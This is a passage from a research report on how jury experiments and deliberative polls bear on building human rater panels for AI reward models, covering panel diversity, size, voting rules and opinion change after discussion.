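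*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) compares explicit reward models across juries and voting rules, but the jurors are simulated. Each juror has a reward model that scores a response on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity, and adds up the scores using that juror's weights. Freedman set the weights by hand to imitate people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving each century either a majority and a minority outlook or two equal camps. Juries of 30 then chose among several answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

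When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury drew equally on all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's favorite under rules based on first choices, such as plurality and instant-runoff voting. Under rules based on the whole ranking, such as the Borda count, it usually chose the 20th-century jury's favorite.

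Freedman chose the weights, so these results show what can happen, not how often it would happen with real raters. They do suggest that the voting rule influences the outcome more when the panel is more diverse, so a developer can't treat the two decisions as separate. The simulated jurors also keep the same preferences throughout, whatever the voting rule. Real jurors may talk and vote differently depending on whether they know they need unanimity or only a bare majority.

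## What mock-jury experiments show about membership, size and voting rules

Freedman's simulated jurors kept their opinions whatever the voting rule, but real people's opinions may depend on it. Trial juries are among the best-studied small panels that talk before they decide. Jury research predates language models, but it varies the same things a developer would: who sits on the panel, how many people it has, and how many must agree.

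In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch a summary of a trial, usually record a private verdict, and then deliberate until they agree or run out of time. The private verdicts let researchers separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. Researchers can also assign volunteers to juries at random, which rules out many of the differences that confound comparisons between real juries.

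*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. Of these, 136 used mock juries, and the rest used court records, interviews with former jurors, or field studies of real juries. Mock juries typically had 30 minutes to decide, though one experiment allowed only one minute.

Jury researchers seldom know the right verdict, so they use a substitute, such as the judge's opinion. In the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided about 3,500 real jury trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of them, while the jury was more lenient in 19 percent and harsher in 3 percent. Like the judges, the safety experts in DICES were stricter than the crowd far more often than they were more lenient, but neither comparison establishes who was right.

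Trials and rating tasks differ in two ways that limit every prediction that follows. The first is the time spent on each decision. In the experiment described next, racially mixed juries of six talked for about 50 minutes on average, or five person-hours per verdict. Discussing each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts for that long would take about 165,000 person-hours. The second is that a court has to convict or acquit, whereas a reward model can learn directly from a seven-to-five split.

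### How the other members change a juror

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty. They watched a half-hour summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting two White victims. Neither could identify the attacker's face, and hair and semen from the scene were consistent with the defendant's but were not definite matches.

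Fourteen juries had six White members, and fifteen had four White and two Black members. Sommers seated two Black jurors instead of one because a lone dissenter is especially likely to give way. Jurors could see who was on their jury from the start. They voted privately, then had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

| Measure | White jurors, all-White juries | White jurors, mixed juries | Black jurors, mixed juries |
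|---|---|---|---|
| Voted guilty before discussion | 50.5% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Estimated chance that the defendant did it | 69% | 61% | 54% |
| New case facts raised, per person | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Factual errors, per person | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| New race-related points, per person | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

White jurors who knew they would deliberate with Black jurors were less inclined to convict, before any discussion of the case began. In mixed groups, 30.7 percent of people voted guilty, about 20 points fewer than in all-White groups. If the White members of mixed groups had voted like those in all-White groups, the figure would have been about 42 percent. The Black jurors' own votes therefore account for about 8 points of the difference, and the change in White jurors' votes accounts for the other 12.

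In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between "guilty" and "not guilty" is +0.02 for the all-White groups and −0.81 for the mixed ones. Replacing some White jurors' votes with Black jurors' votes, and changing nothing else, would move the all-White groups' gap only to −0.31. Jury learning, which fills a simulated jury with predicted ratings, can reproduce only this smaller change, because its predictions come from people who rated without knowing who else was on the panel.

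The exact split is uncertain because the 17-point difference between the 71 White voters in mixed groups and the 99 in the others has a margin of error of about 15 points.

A developer who assembles a mixed panel should therefore expect two effects, one from the new members' own labels and one from how their presence changes the other members' labels. The second effect can change even labels that this report counts as independent, because it appeared before the jurors had seen one another's answers or reasons. But it probably requires people to see, or at least know, who their colleagues are. Contract workers who rate alone at home don't know this, so quotas alone would produce only the first effect.

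Mixed juries talked for 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for all-White juries. They also mentioned more of the 46 case facts on a checklist, averaging 30.5 against 25.9. Black jurors each raised only slightly more new facts than White jurors in all-White groups, so most of the difference came from White jurors in mixed groups. Longer discussions may explain some of it, since all-White juries covered slightly more facts per minute.

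Racially mixed juries made an average of 4.1 inaccurate statements about the case, compared with 7.3 for all-White juries, even though the mixed juries talked for longer. Both kinds of jury left about a third of their errors uncorrected, so there is no sign that the mixed juries were better at catching mistakes.

This benefit differs from the one in the theory of correlated errors, because the existing members seem to have become more careful. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, but acknowledges that they may only have wanted the group's approval. The explanation matters for raters because worry about prejudice might make them more attentive to a hostile joke about immigrants without making them check a tax calculation more carefully.

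The mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. In all five all-White juries where someone raised it, another member objected that it was irrelevant, compared with two of the nine mixed juries where it came up. Similarly, a homogeneous rating panel might miss a harm even when one of its members has noticed it.

Sommers also varied the questionnaire that jurors filled in before the trial. Half of the juries answered questions about race, such as whether a suspect's race affects how police treat them. Before discussion, 34 percent of these jurors voted guilty, compared with 47 percent of jurors who answered neutral questions. This 13-point difference was roughly two-thirds as large as the effect of changing the juries' membership. A developer who compares two panels should give both the same introduction and training examples, or the comparison may measure the effect of those materials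 instead.

### Does a better discussion give a better verdict?

Sommers couldn't test whether membership changed the final verdicts, because only one of the 29 juries convicted. Sixteen acquitted and twelve failed to agree. Even a difference in verdicts wouldn't have shown which juries were right.

Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to testing accuracy by varying the strength of the evidence. As Bergold explains in an article for the psychology society SPSP, 433 Black and White community members formed juries of four to seven people and saw either a stronger or a weaker case against the defendant. Diverse juries analyzed the evidence at a higher level, for instance by pointing out contradictions where other juries only repeated testimony. But they were no better at distinguishing the strong case from the weak one. Juries of all kinds gave verdicts in line with the evidence, so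 there may have been little room for improvement.

In a second experiment, 329 students first played a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel richer and more powerful than others. Groups that mixed the two kinds of students again reasoned at a higher level than groups whose members felt equally powerful. If panels are judged on correct answers, though, better reasoning matters only when it leads to more correct labels, and the first experiment found no such gain. A developer could easily repeat that test by adding pairs in which one response contains a known error and counting how often mixed and uniform panels choose the response without the error.

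Real trials are less controlled than mock-jury experiments, but their verdicts have consequences. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) studied jury pools in Florida. A pool is the group of people summoned for a trial, from which the lawyers and judge select the jury. Juries from all-White pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. When the pool contained at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

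Chance largely determines who is in the jury pool on a given day, so the cases that come before all-White and mixed pools should be similar on average. This makes comparing pools more reliable than comparing seated juries, whose members the lawyers picked with the particular case in mind. Anwar and colleagues found that the effect of the pool's racial makeup was much larger than the correlation between conviction rates and the race of seated jurors would suggest.

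A Black person in the jury pool may also affect the verdict without serving on the jury, possibly because each side can reject only so many candidates without giving a cause. A prosecutor who uses a rejection on one person can't use it on another, so the rest of the jury changes. The nearest equivalent in rating work is the screening stage. A developer who invites a diverse group of applicants and then keeps those who agree most with the company's staff may end up with a panel quite unlike the pool. However, the 16-point gap is evidence about how juries treat defendants of different races, so it suggests that membership will matter most where an item concerns a group that the panel lacks.

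### Six members or twelve

In the 1970s the US Supreme Court allowed juries of fewer than twelve people, on the premise that they would perform just as well. Saks and Marti tested this in a 1997 meta-analysis of 17 studies, covering about 15,000 jurors on 2,061 juries of six or twelve members. According to Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, a summary drawing on their work, larger juries are more likely to include members of racial minorities, deliberate for longer and recall testimony more accurately. They also more often fail to reach a verdict.

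Smaller juries are less likely to include minority members. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, a randomly selected jury of six has a 47 percent chance of including at least one of its members, and a jury of twelve has a 72 percent chance. The chances of including at least two, the number Sommers thought necessary to resist pressure, are 11 percent and 34 percent. A developer can use quotas to guarantee a minority two seats on a panel of six, but cannot do this for every minority at once.

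Florida Tech also reports that larger juries reach fewer wrong decisions. This is the hardest of the claims to check because there is no agreed list of correct verdicts. It fits the Condorcet jury theorem, but the theorem also predicts fewer errors from a larger panel that votes without talking.

Larger juries' advantage in memory probably won't carry over to rater panels. Twelve people remember more of a long trial than six because each retains different parts of it, but raters usually have both responses in front of them. A larger panel could still help with facts that aren't on the screen, since it is more likely to include someone who knows the correct dosage or recognizes an insult.

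Some members of a large jury may take little part in its deliberation. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Twelve (not so) angry men* reports that up to a third of jurors take no active part, while the three most talkative use half of the time, twice their equal share on a jury of twelve. In at least one experiment reviewed by Devine and colleagues, participation was more equal in juries of six.

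A large panel represents a population better, but people get a fairer share of the discussion in a small one. A developer could recruit many raters and divide them into small groups, provided it counts each group's labels separately. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* found in computer simulations that juries did better with equal representation when subgroups had different information, but that limiting communication between the subgroups could also improve accuracy. Because the jurors were simulated, this is only a further reason to try dividing the raters.

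### The majority usually wins

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how they had voted on the first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. Later research, including many mock-jury studies, has found the same tendency. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) add in *Explaining Jury Verdicts* that in laboratory studies, a majority of two-thirds or more usually wins, while juries without one generally acquit or fail to agree.

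Some researchers concluded that the outcome is settled before deliberation starts. *A Jury of One* recounts that others regard deliberation as the main source of the jury's reliability, since members can pool what they know and correct one another's mistakes. The 90 percent figure is consistent with both views, because a strong case persuades most jurors before the first ballot and would persuade the rest afterward even if nobody felt pressure to conform.

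If a rating panel must settle on one label, how often discussion reverses its initial majority puts a rough limit on what it can gain from talking. Suppose discussion reverses the majority on 100 of 1,000 items. If 70 of these reversals correct an error and 30 introduce one, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If all 100 corrected an error, it would rise by 10. Whether the gain is worth the cost depends on how much extra independent labels would improve accuracy for the same money. Reversals may be more common among raters than jurors, because people are often narrowly split on preference pairs before discussion.

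The voting rule determines when a majority can return a verdict without persuading the remaining jurors. In the best-known experiment on this (Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 1983), juries of twelve considered the same murder case and needed eight, ten or all twelve votes for a verdict. Juries that needed unanimity deliberated longest, and jurors in the minority took a larger part in their discussions. The rule had little effect on which verdicts juries returned, but juries that needed unanimity failed to agree more often.

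The voting rule affects the discussion so much because it determines how many juries can reach a verdict on the first ballot. If twelve jurors come from a population in which 70 percent lean toward A, at least eight will choose A on the first ballot in 72 percent of juries, at least ten in 25 percent, and all twelve in just over 1 percent. Most juries could therefore finish before a dissenter had spoken if eight votes were enough, but nearly all would have to hear from a dissenter if the verdict had to be unanimous.

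Other experiments in the review by Devine and colleagues had partly similar results. In one, juries that had to reach a unanimous verdict disagreed more, showed more emotion and shared more information. Several found no effect of the voting rule on verdicts, and at least two of these also found no effect on how long juries deliberated.

Rater panels that must agree will therefore probably give more attention to minority arguments than majority-rule panels do, but will not often choose different labels. If they leave hard items undecided and the developer drops those items, the data will contain too many easy ones. Raters may also agree for bad reasons. Holding out delays the next of several hundred items and may reduce the day's pay, so a rater has a stronger incentive to give in than a juror, who is deciding a single case with a great deal at stake for the defendant.

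### Minds that change without changing the verdict

Because any member can block a verdict under unanimity, minorities might have real power over the result. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data on 2,694 people randomly assigned to 449 mock juries of six. The juries decided, on a scale from 0 to 8, how severely to punish companies whose conduct had injured someone, and then how much money each company should pay. In one case, an employer had exposed a secretary to radiation from a computer.

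Jurors of color generally favored harsher punishment. After the first round of discussion, jurors of all races privately favored harsher punishment when more of their fellow jurors were people of color. Yet juries with more people of color did not reach harsher unanimous verdicts than all-White juries.

Being outnumbered was only part of the reason. A juror whose opinion is far from the rest of the group usually has less influence on the verdict. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a post on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that this disadvantage was about 50 percent larger for jurors of color than for White jurors with equally unusual opinions. The researchers didn't yet know why, but they planned to check the transcripts for differences in who spoke early and who repeated their preferred verdict.

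*Minds, Not Votes* re-analyzed the same data and reproduced every figure in the three main tables. It corrected the margins of error, because people who have just talked to one another do not provide independent evidence. After the correction, one comparison between levels of diversity remained statistically significant, but a finer one did not. The main finding about private opinions still holds, though it is less certain how many jurors of color are needed to produce the effect.

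If the developer keeps only the label the group agreed on, most of the effect of a diverse membership may be lost before training begins. Asking each member for a private label after the discussion would preserve that effect. Courts have no use for a record of private votes, but a reward model can train on all six labels as easily as on one. The six labels would still count for fewer than six independent votes, because the members would have heard one another's views.

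Raters may need less protection from social pressure when they discuss in writing and don't know one another's race. But anonymity could also remove the benefit Sommers found, which depended on jurors knowing who they would deliberate with. A developer can't determine from either experiment which effect would be larger.

### When the choice of answers shapes the verdict

Most mock jurors choose between guilty and not guilty. Scotland's traditional system offers a third verdict, "not proven", which also acquits the defendant. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) compared the two systems using combined data from ten mock trials. Conviction rates were lower with three verdicts, and the Scottish Government (2024) notes in a letter that the result holds for assault, rape and homicide.

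The third verdict seems to lower the conviction rate, because it draws some people who would otherwise have convicted as well as people who would have acquitted. Rating forms often contain a similar option, such as "about the same" or "unsure". If raters who lean toward one side are more likely to use it, adding the option changes the balance among the remaining labels, and so changes the score gap. Two panels with different forms could differ for this reason alone. A developer can test for this by giving each form to a random half of one panel.

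### When one side has the easier argument

In many mock juries, a faction that favors acquittal is more likely to prevail than an equally large one that favors conviction. MacCoun and Kerr documented this leniency asymmetry in a 1988 meta-analysis. Jurors who favor conviction have to remove any reasonable doubt the other side raises, because a criminal jury must acquit if one remains.

The members of Sommers's all-White juries were evenly divided before discussion, yet nine of the fourteen juries acquitted, four failed to agree and one convicted.

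Some later studies of real juries found no leniency asymmetry, or found the opposite. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that these studies' coding hid part of the effect. When they corrected the coding in three of the studies, the asymmetry reappeared, though it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest this is because evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided, while experimenters deliberately choose close cases. Preference pairs that divide raters are more like those close cases, so the larger mock-jury effect may be the better guide to rater panels.

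The burden of proof carries over from juries to raters, but the leniency does not. If the guidelines tell raters to mark a response unsafe when in doubt, those who consider it unsafe need only raise a doubt, and discussion should make the panel stricter. Suppose the public is evenly divided over a response and panels of six follow their initial majority, but every three-to-three split ends as "unsafe". About 31 percent of panels start with such a split, so 66 percent of the final labels will be "unsafe". The score gap would be 0.65 instead of zero.

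Such a shift is not a fault when the standard is the designer's rule and the designer wants caution, but it distorts a measurement of current views. Developers who want neither side to start with an advantage could avoid wording that names a default answer, though some arguments may be easier to make whatever the guidelines specify. For example, a rater can point out one wrong date in a response much faster than they can explain why that response is still the more useful of the two.

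### Severity and group polarization

In civil cases, discussion can push juries toward harsher decisions. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied about 500 mock juries that set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a company, on top of compensation for the victim. They compared the judgments members gave privately before discussion with the group's decision. Karpowitz and colleagues probably analyzed data from the same experiment, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence about deliberation.

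When juries set an amount of money, they tended to award more than their median member had proposed before deliberating. Sunstein and colleagues call this the severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. The asymmetry favors harshness in money awards and leniency in criminal trials, so the direction of the shift depends on the question the panel has to answer.

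When jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This is group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. Members of the group usually end up closer together, though the word "polarization" can suggest otherwise. In a hypothetical example, six jurors privately rate one company's conduct at 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 8, and another's at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. After discussion they might agree on 7 for the first and 1 for the second, which would widen the gap between the two companies' average ratings from 4 points to 6.

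Psychologists usually give two explanations. One is that people like to be at least as committed as their group to whatever it seems to value. The other is that a group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side, some of them new to each member. Sommers notes a related pattern in research on juries, where a large majority leads jurors to spend more of the discussion on information in its favor. Bauer and Haret's model of disclosure instead assumes that the dissenters do the talking. Which happens on a rating panel depends partly on who is invited to speak first under its format.

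For a reward model, polarization would widen score gaps but rarely reverse them. If a panel that favors A by 70 to 30 moves to 85 to 15 after discussion, the score gap grows from 0.85 to 1.73. The wider gap exaggerates the public's present preference. But if one of the responses is correct and the raters are fairly reliable, vote shares understate the probability that the majority is right, so the wider gap may be more accurate.

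The effect is more troubling for items near the middle. Two responses of almost equal quality might begin with average ratings of 4.2 and 3.8 and end at 5 and 3. Training would then treat a trivial difference as a clear preference.

Individual jurors' dollar awards were erratic, presumably because no natural scale connects outrage to a sum of money, and deliberation made the juries' awards even less predictable. The median of six independent figures should be steadier than any one person's, so these juries would have done better on this measure without talking. Developers rarely ask raters for dollar amounts, but answers to other open-ended questions, such as how many people an answer could harm, might show the same pattern. For such questions, combining private estimates looks safer than asking a group to agree on a number.

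Mock juries have no moderator and usually no briefing beyond the trial, so their polarization may not occur in moderated public forums. A developer can detect polarization on a rating panel by recording private labels before the discussion and including some items that raters lean toward rating high and others they lean toward rating low. If high ratings rise and low ones fall, the discussion has polarized the panel, but if nearly all ratings move in one direction, a one-sided burden of proof is the more likely cause.

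## What deliberative polls show about opinions before and after discussion

Unlike a mock jury, a deliberative poll has a moderator, a balanced briefing and a much larger sample, and it does not require a verdict. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to measure the public's considered views rather than its current ones. Since 2023, Meta and other companies have used it to ask the public how AI systems should behave.

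### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The survey organization NORC recruited them as a stratified random sample, drawing people at random within groups so that the whole sample would resemble the country's voters. Before seeing any material, each person rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

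Participants then received a briefing with the best evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it for balance. The organizers randomly assigned participants to moderated groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Each group discussed the proposals and agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before going home, participants confidentially completed the first questionnaire again. A control group of 844 voters answered both surveys without the briefing or discussions.

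Deliberative polls need a control group because people's answers change when they are simply asked twice. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined two large polls that Stanford ran with Meta and found that the controls' opinions consistently moved closer together between the surveys. Without controls, a researcher could wrongly attribute this convergence to discussion.

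Fishkin and colleagues say they ask for no group decision because they want to study individual opinions without pressure to conform. They say they include discussion because, in earlier polls that tested the format's parts separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

A deliberative poll measures a population's considered views only if the sample resembles the population in its opinions as well as its demographics, and the event provides conditions in which people think well. A control group can show that the event changed people's answers, but not that the new answers are better.

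The method also takes a lot of participants' time. Each of the five issues had 90-minute sessions in small groups and with experts. If there was one session of each kind per issue, the event took about 167 person-hours per proposal, more than thirty times the person-hours Sommers's mock juries needed to reach a verdict. A developer could therefore use the method only for general rules, such as when a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, and would need another way to apply those rules to particular answers.

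### Democrats and Republicans in the same room

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized. On each one, at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a position leaned toward their party's extreme. After the weekend, participants' policy views were much less polarized, and they were much less hostile toward the other party.

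"Depolarizing" here includes even cases in which the parties move further apart but end up on the same side of the midpoint. If Republicans moved from 4 to 6 and Democrats from 7 to 10, the gap would grow from 3 points to 4, yet the proposal would count as depolarized because both parties now favored it. This definition makes sense for a legislature, which has to pass or reject a bill, but it is less useful for a developer who wants to know whether two groups of raters still want different things.

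In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used questions from four American deliberative polls, including the one in Dallas. They found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale, a statistically significant but modest change.

PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) summarizes follow-up research in which participants moderated their views in the short run and eventually went back to their old ones, though they remained more likely to take part in civic life. Some effects on behavior may have lasted longer. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, compares participants' voting intentions in October 2020 with a statistical model's predictions and finds the largest differences among moderates and people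 without college degrees.

### What people concluded about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta's Community Forum applied the method to chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. Participants discussed 38 proposals by video over a weekend. They met in 166 groups, according to the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken, intervening when someone was uncivil and leading the group through the arguments on each side.

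The table gives the percentage of participants who supported five of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| A chatbot should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
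| use data such as online activity to personalize answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| give predictable answers if its main purpose is information | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75 | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| say that it is a bot in every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |

In the first row, more Americans favored the silent use of past conversations than opposed it before the discussions (44 percent to 36), but opponents led by 52 to 34 afterward. Opinion in Spain also reversed. If the American figures were votes between two responses, the Bradley–Terry gap would go from +0.20 to −0.42, so a reward model would learn the opposite preference.

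Opinions about reminders changed almost as much. In the United States, a notice in every answer was the most popular option before the discussions, but afterward it ranked below both occasional reminders and a single notice at registration.

Some of the movement came from people who had no opinion at first. In Germany, support for predictable answers rose by 12 points, while opposition fell by less than 1 point and "don't know" answers fell from 14 percent to 3 percent. Here discussion may have created opinions more than it changed them. Ratings of this kind collected before discussion are more likely to be what Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes.

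Other opinions hardly changed. Brazilians were far more willing than Germans to let a chatbot use their online activity, and a weekend of discussion narrowed that gap only from 37 points to 33. Chang and colleagues emphasize that an opinion people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered view. Discussion in four separate countries gives no reason to expect that one set of rules would suit all of them.

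The samples were less random than the design suggests. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, and about 5,500 were interested in taking part. Chang's team invited about 4,000 of them to the discussions and 39 percent came, while 74 percent of those assigned to the control group completed their second survey. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the outset, but people who give up a weekend may differ from people who fill in a second questionnaire. YouGov weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but this weighting can't fully correct for an interest in AI.

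The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose between the surveys, from 60 to 71 percent. Using a chatbot might itself make someone less supportive of constant reminders, even without any argument from the group.

Later polls have turned to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which had 503 participants in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones, but they became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025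 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Judging by the 2023 figures, this preference doesn't seem to settle how often they would want a reminder.

Raters may be willing to let an agent act only if they can approve the last step, and a preference pair can easily leave out that option. If neither response asks for approval, raters can only choose between an agent that goes ahead and one that refuses, and their labels will make them look more opposed to agents than they are. Discussion can help a developer learn which responses to show raters, as well as which one they prefer.

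*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the same laboratory held in October 2025 on Colorado's AI act. The poll included 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care or housing, so the poll is more about companies' legal duties than about how a chatbot should answer. The Colorado results are also imprecise, because even a perfectly random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a single percentage, compared with 7 for a sample of 202.

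Several of these events left people more favorable toward AI. In the Meta forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran a deliberative poll on governments' use of AI to place refugees, help people into work and decide on parole (abstract on the page from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law). Participants became more supportive after learning about these uses, and comparison with a control group suggests that the event caused the change. That comparison can't show whether people learned something true and reassuring or responded to how the briefing presented the issue.

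### When everyone in the room already agrees

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) found nearly the opposite of depolarization in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after.

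On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. People within each group agreed more with one another afterward, while the two cities' opinions moved further apart. The same group polarization occurred in mock jurors' punishment ratings, but here it went in both directions on the same questions.

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) replied in *Deliberative Distortions?* that deliberative polls don't work this way. They examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 polls, and looked for three distortions: opinions within a group becoming more alike, the group's average moving toward the nearer end of the scale, and the group drifting toward the initial views of its socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular pattern of any of these. Opinions became very slightly more alike, and averages moved,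 if anything, slightly toward the middle.

Fishkin invented the method being tested, but the result draws on far more groups than the Colorado study. The result is also an average, so some groups may have polarized while others moderated. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers that split about evenly on whether deliberation increases or decreases polarization.

The two studies may not conflict. As an invented example, suppose liberals average 8 on some question and conservatives average 2. If each side talks only among itself and moves one point outward, the averages become 9 and 1. If the sides meet in mixed groups, each group starts near 5 and has no clear lean to exaggerate, so liberals might move to 7 and conservatives to 3. The overall average is 5 in both cases, so a reward model trained on pooled labels could look much the same after either kind of discussion, even though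 one widened the division and the other narrowed it.

### Which parts of the format matter

The Colorado groups differed from a deliberative poll in several ways at once, so comparing the two can't show what explains their different results. Mock juries help a little because they share some features with each.

| Feature | Colorado groups | Mock juries | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in the group | Similar | Left to chance | Mixed by random assignment |
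| Moderator | None | None | A person or software |
| Briefing | No balanced materials | The trial summary | Arguments on both sides, plus experts |
| Group decision | Requested | Required | None |

Mixing opinions is the most plausible explanation, since like-minded people mostly give each other reasons for the same side. But random assignment reliably produces a mixture only when the population is fairly divided. If 80 percent of people favor a response, a random group of three has a 52 percent chance of being unanimous before discussion, and a group of ten has an 11 percent chance. Small groups of raters will therefore often resemble the Colorado groups on lopsided items, unless someone uses the raters' first labels to group them with people who disagree.

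A balanced briefing can supply arguments that nobody in the room would make, which should matter most in one-sided groups. It also gives influence to whoever writes it, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can choose its contents from a neutral standpoint.

The pressure to agree on a verdict probably explains less than one-sided discussion does. In Colorado, people's private answers also became more extreme, so they weren't merely going along with the group in public. Not requiring a verdict may still keep a lone dissenter from changing their label, as the evidence from juries suggests, but it won't stop a one-sided discussion from persuading people.

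Moderators are harder to assess. They can divide speaking time and make sure that a group hears both sides, and the software in Stanford's online polls limits each turn to 45 seconds. Yet moderated groups still influence their members. Goyal and colleagues studied 617 people in 116 online groups at an event on American political and economic reform, using a language model to code 6,232 statements. Group members, including those who hadn't spoken on the topic, moved further toward a proposal the more support speakers in their group expressed for it. The link was stronger when speakers gave better justifications. Statements that were new to the discussion had no comparable effect, which is mildly surprising if polarization comes from hearing new arguments. But the study is observational, and listeners may already have known the arguments that were new to the discussion.

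Labels from people who shared a room are therefore not independent, even when a moderator is present and the group reaches no verdict. If the opinions of any two people in the same room had a correlation of 0.1, the Meta forum's 1,545 participants would provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. Dividing people into many rooms limits this effect, because one persuasive speaker can reach only about ten of them. Recording who sat with whom would let an analyst correct for the remaining correlation.

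### Who changes places

Disagreement can fall because people reconsidered or because everyone moved slightly toward the middle. Goyal and colleagues distinguish the two with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order of people from most opposed to most supportive is the same before and after discussion, and falls as people change places.

Suppose four people answer 1, 3, 7 and 9. If the same people later answer 3, 4, 6 and 7, respectively, τ is 1. If they instead answer 6, 4, 3 and 7, the answers are the same set but τ is 0, because half of the pairs have swapped order. The first pattern could be simple conformity. In the second, the person most opposed has become a supporter and someone who leaned in favor now leans against.

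In two Meta forums with 6,342 and 1,529 participants, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 97 and 93 percent of the questions, respectively. A rater's label before discussion is therefore a weaker guide to that person's label afterward than repeat surveys alone would suggest. Participants' opinions spread out on some questions and converged on others, so a developer can't estimate considered views by shrinking the differences between existing labels.

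### Talking to a model instead of a group

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a language model changes opinions the way a deliberative poll does. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each a topic from one of the four earlier polls, with 65 proposals in all. Three-quarters discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for about ten minutes. The others talked to a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after.

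Average opinions on the 65 proposals tended to change in the same direction as in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so the content of the conversation mattered. But opinions moved further apart where they had moved closer together in the polls.

| Change on the 0-to-10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion, America in One Room questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
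| Spread of opinion, Meta forum questions | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Distance between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

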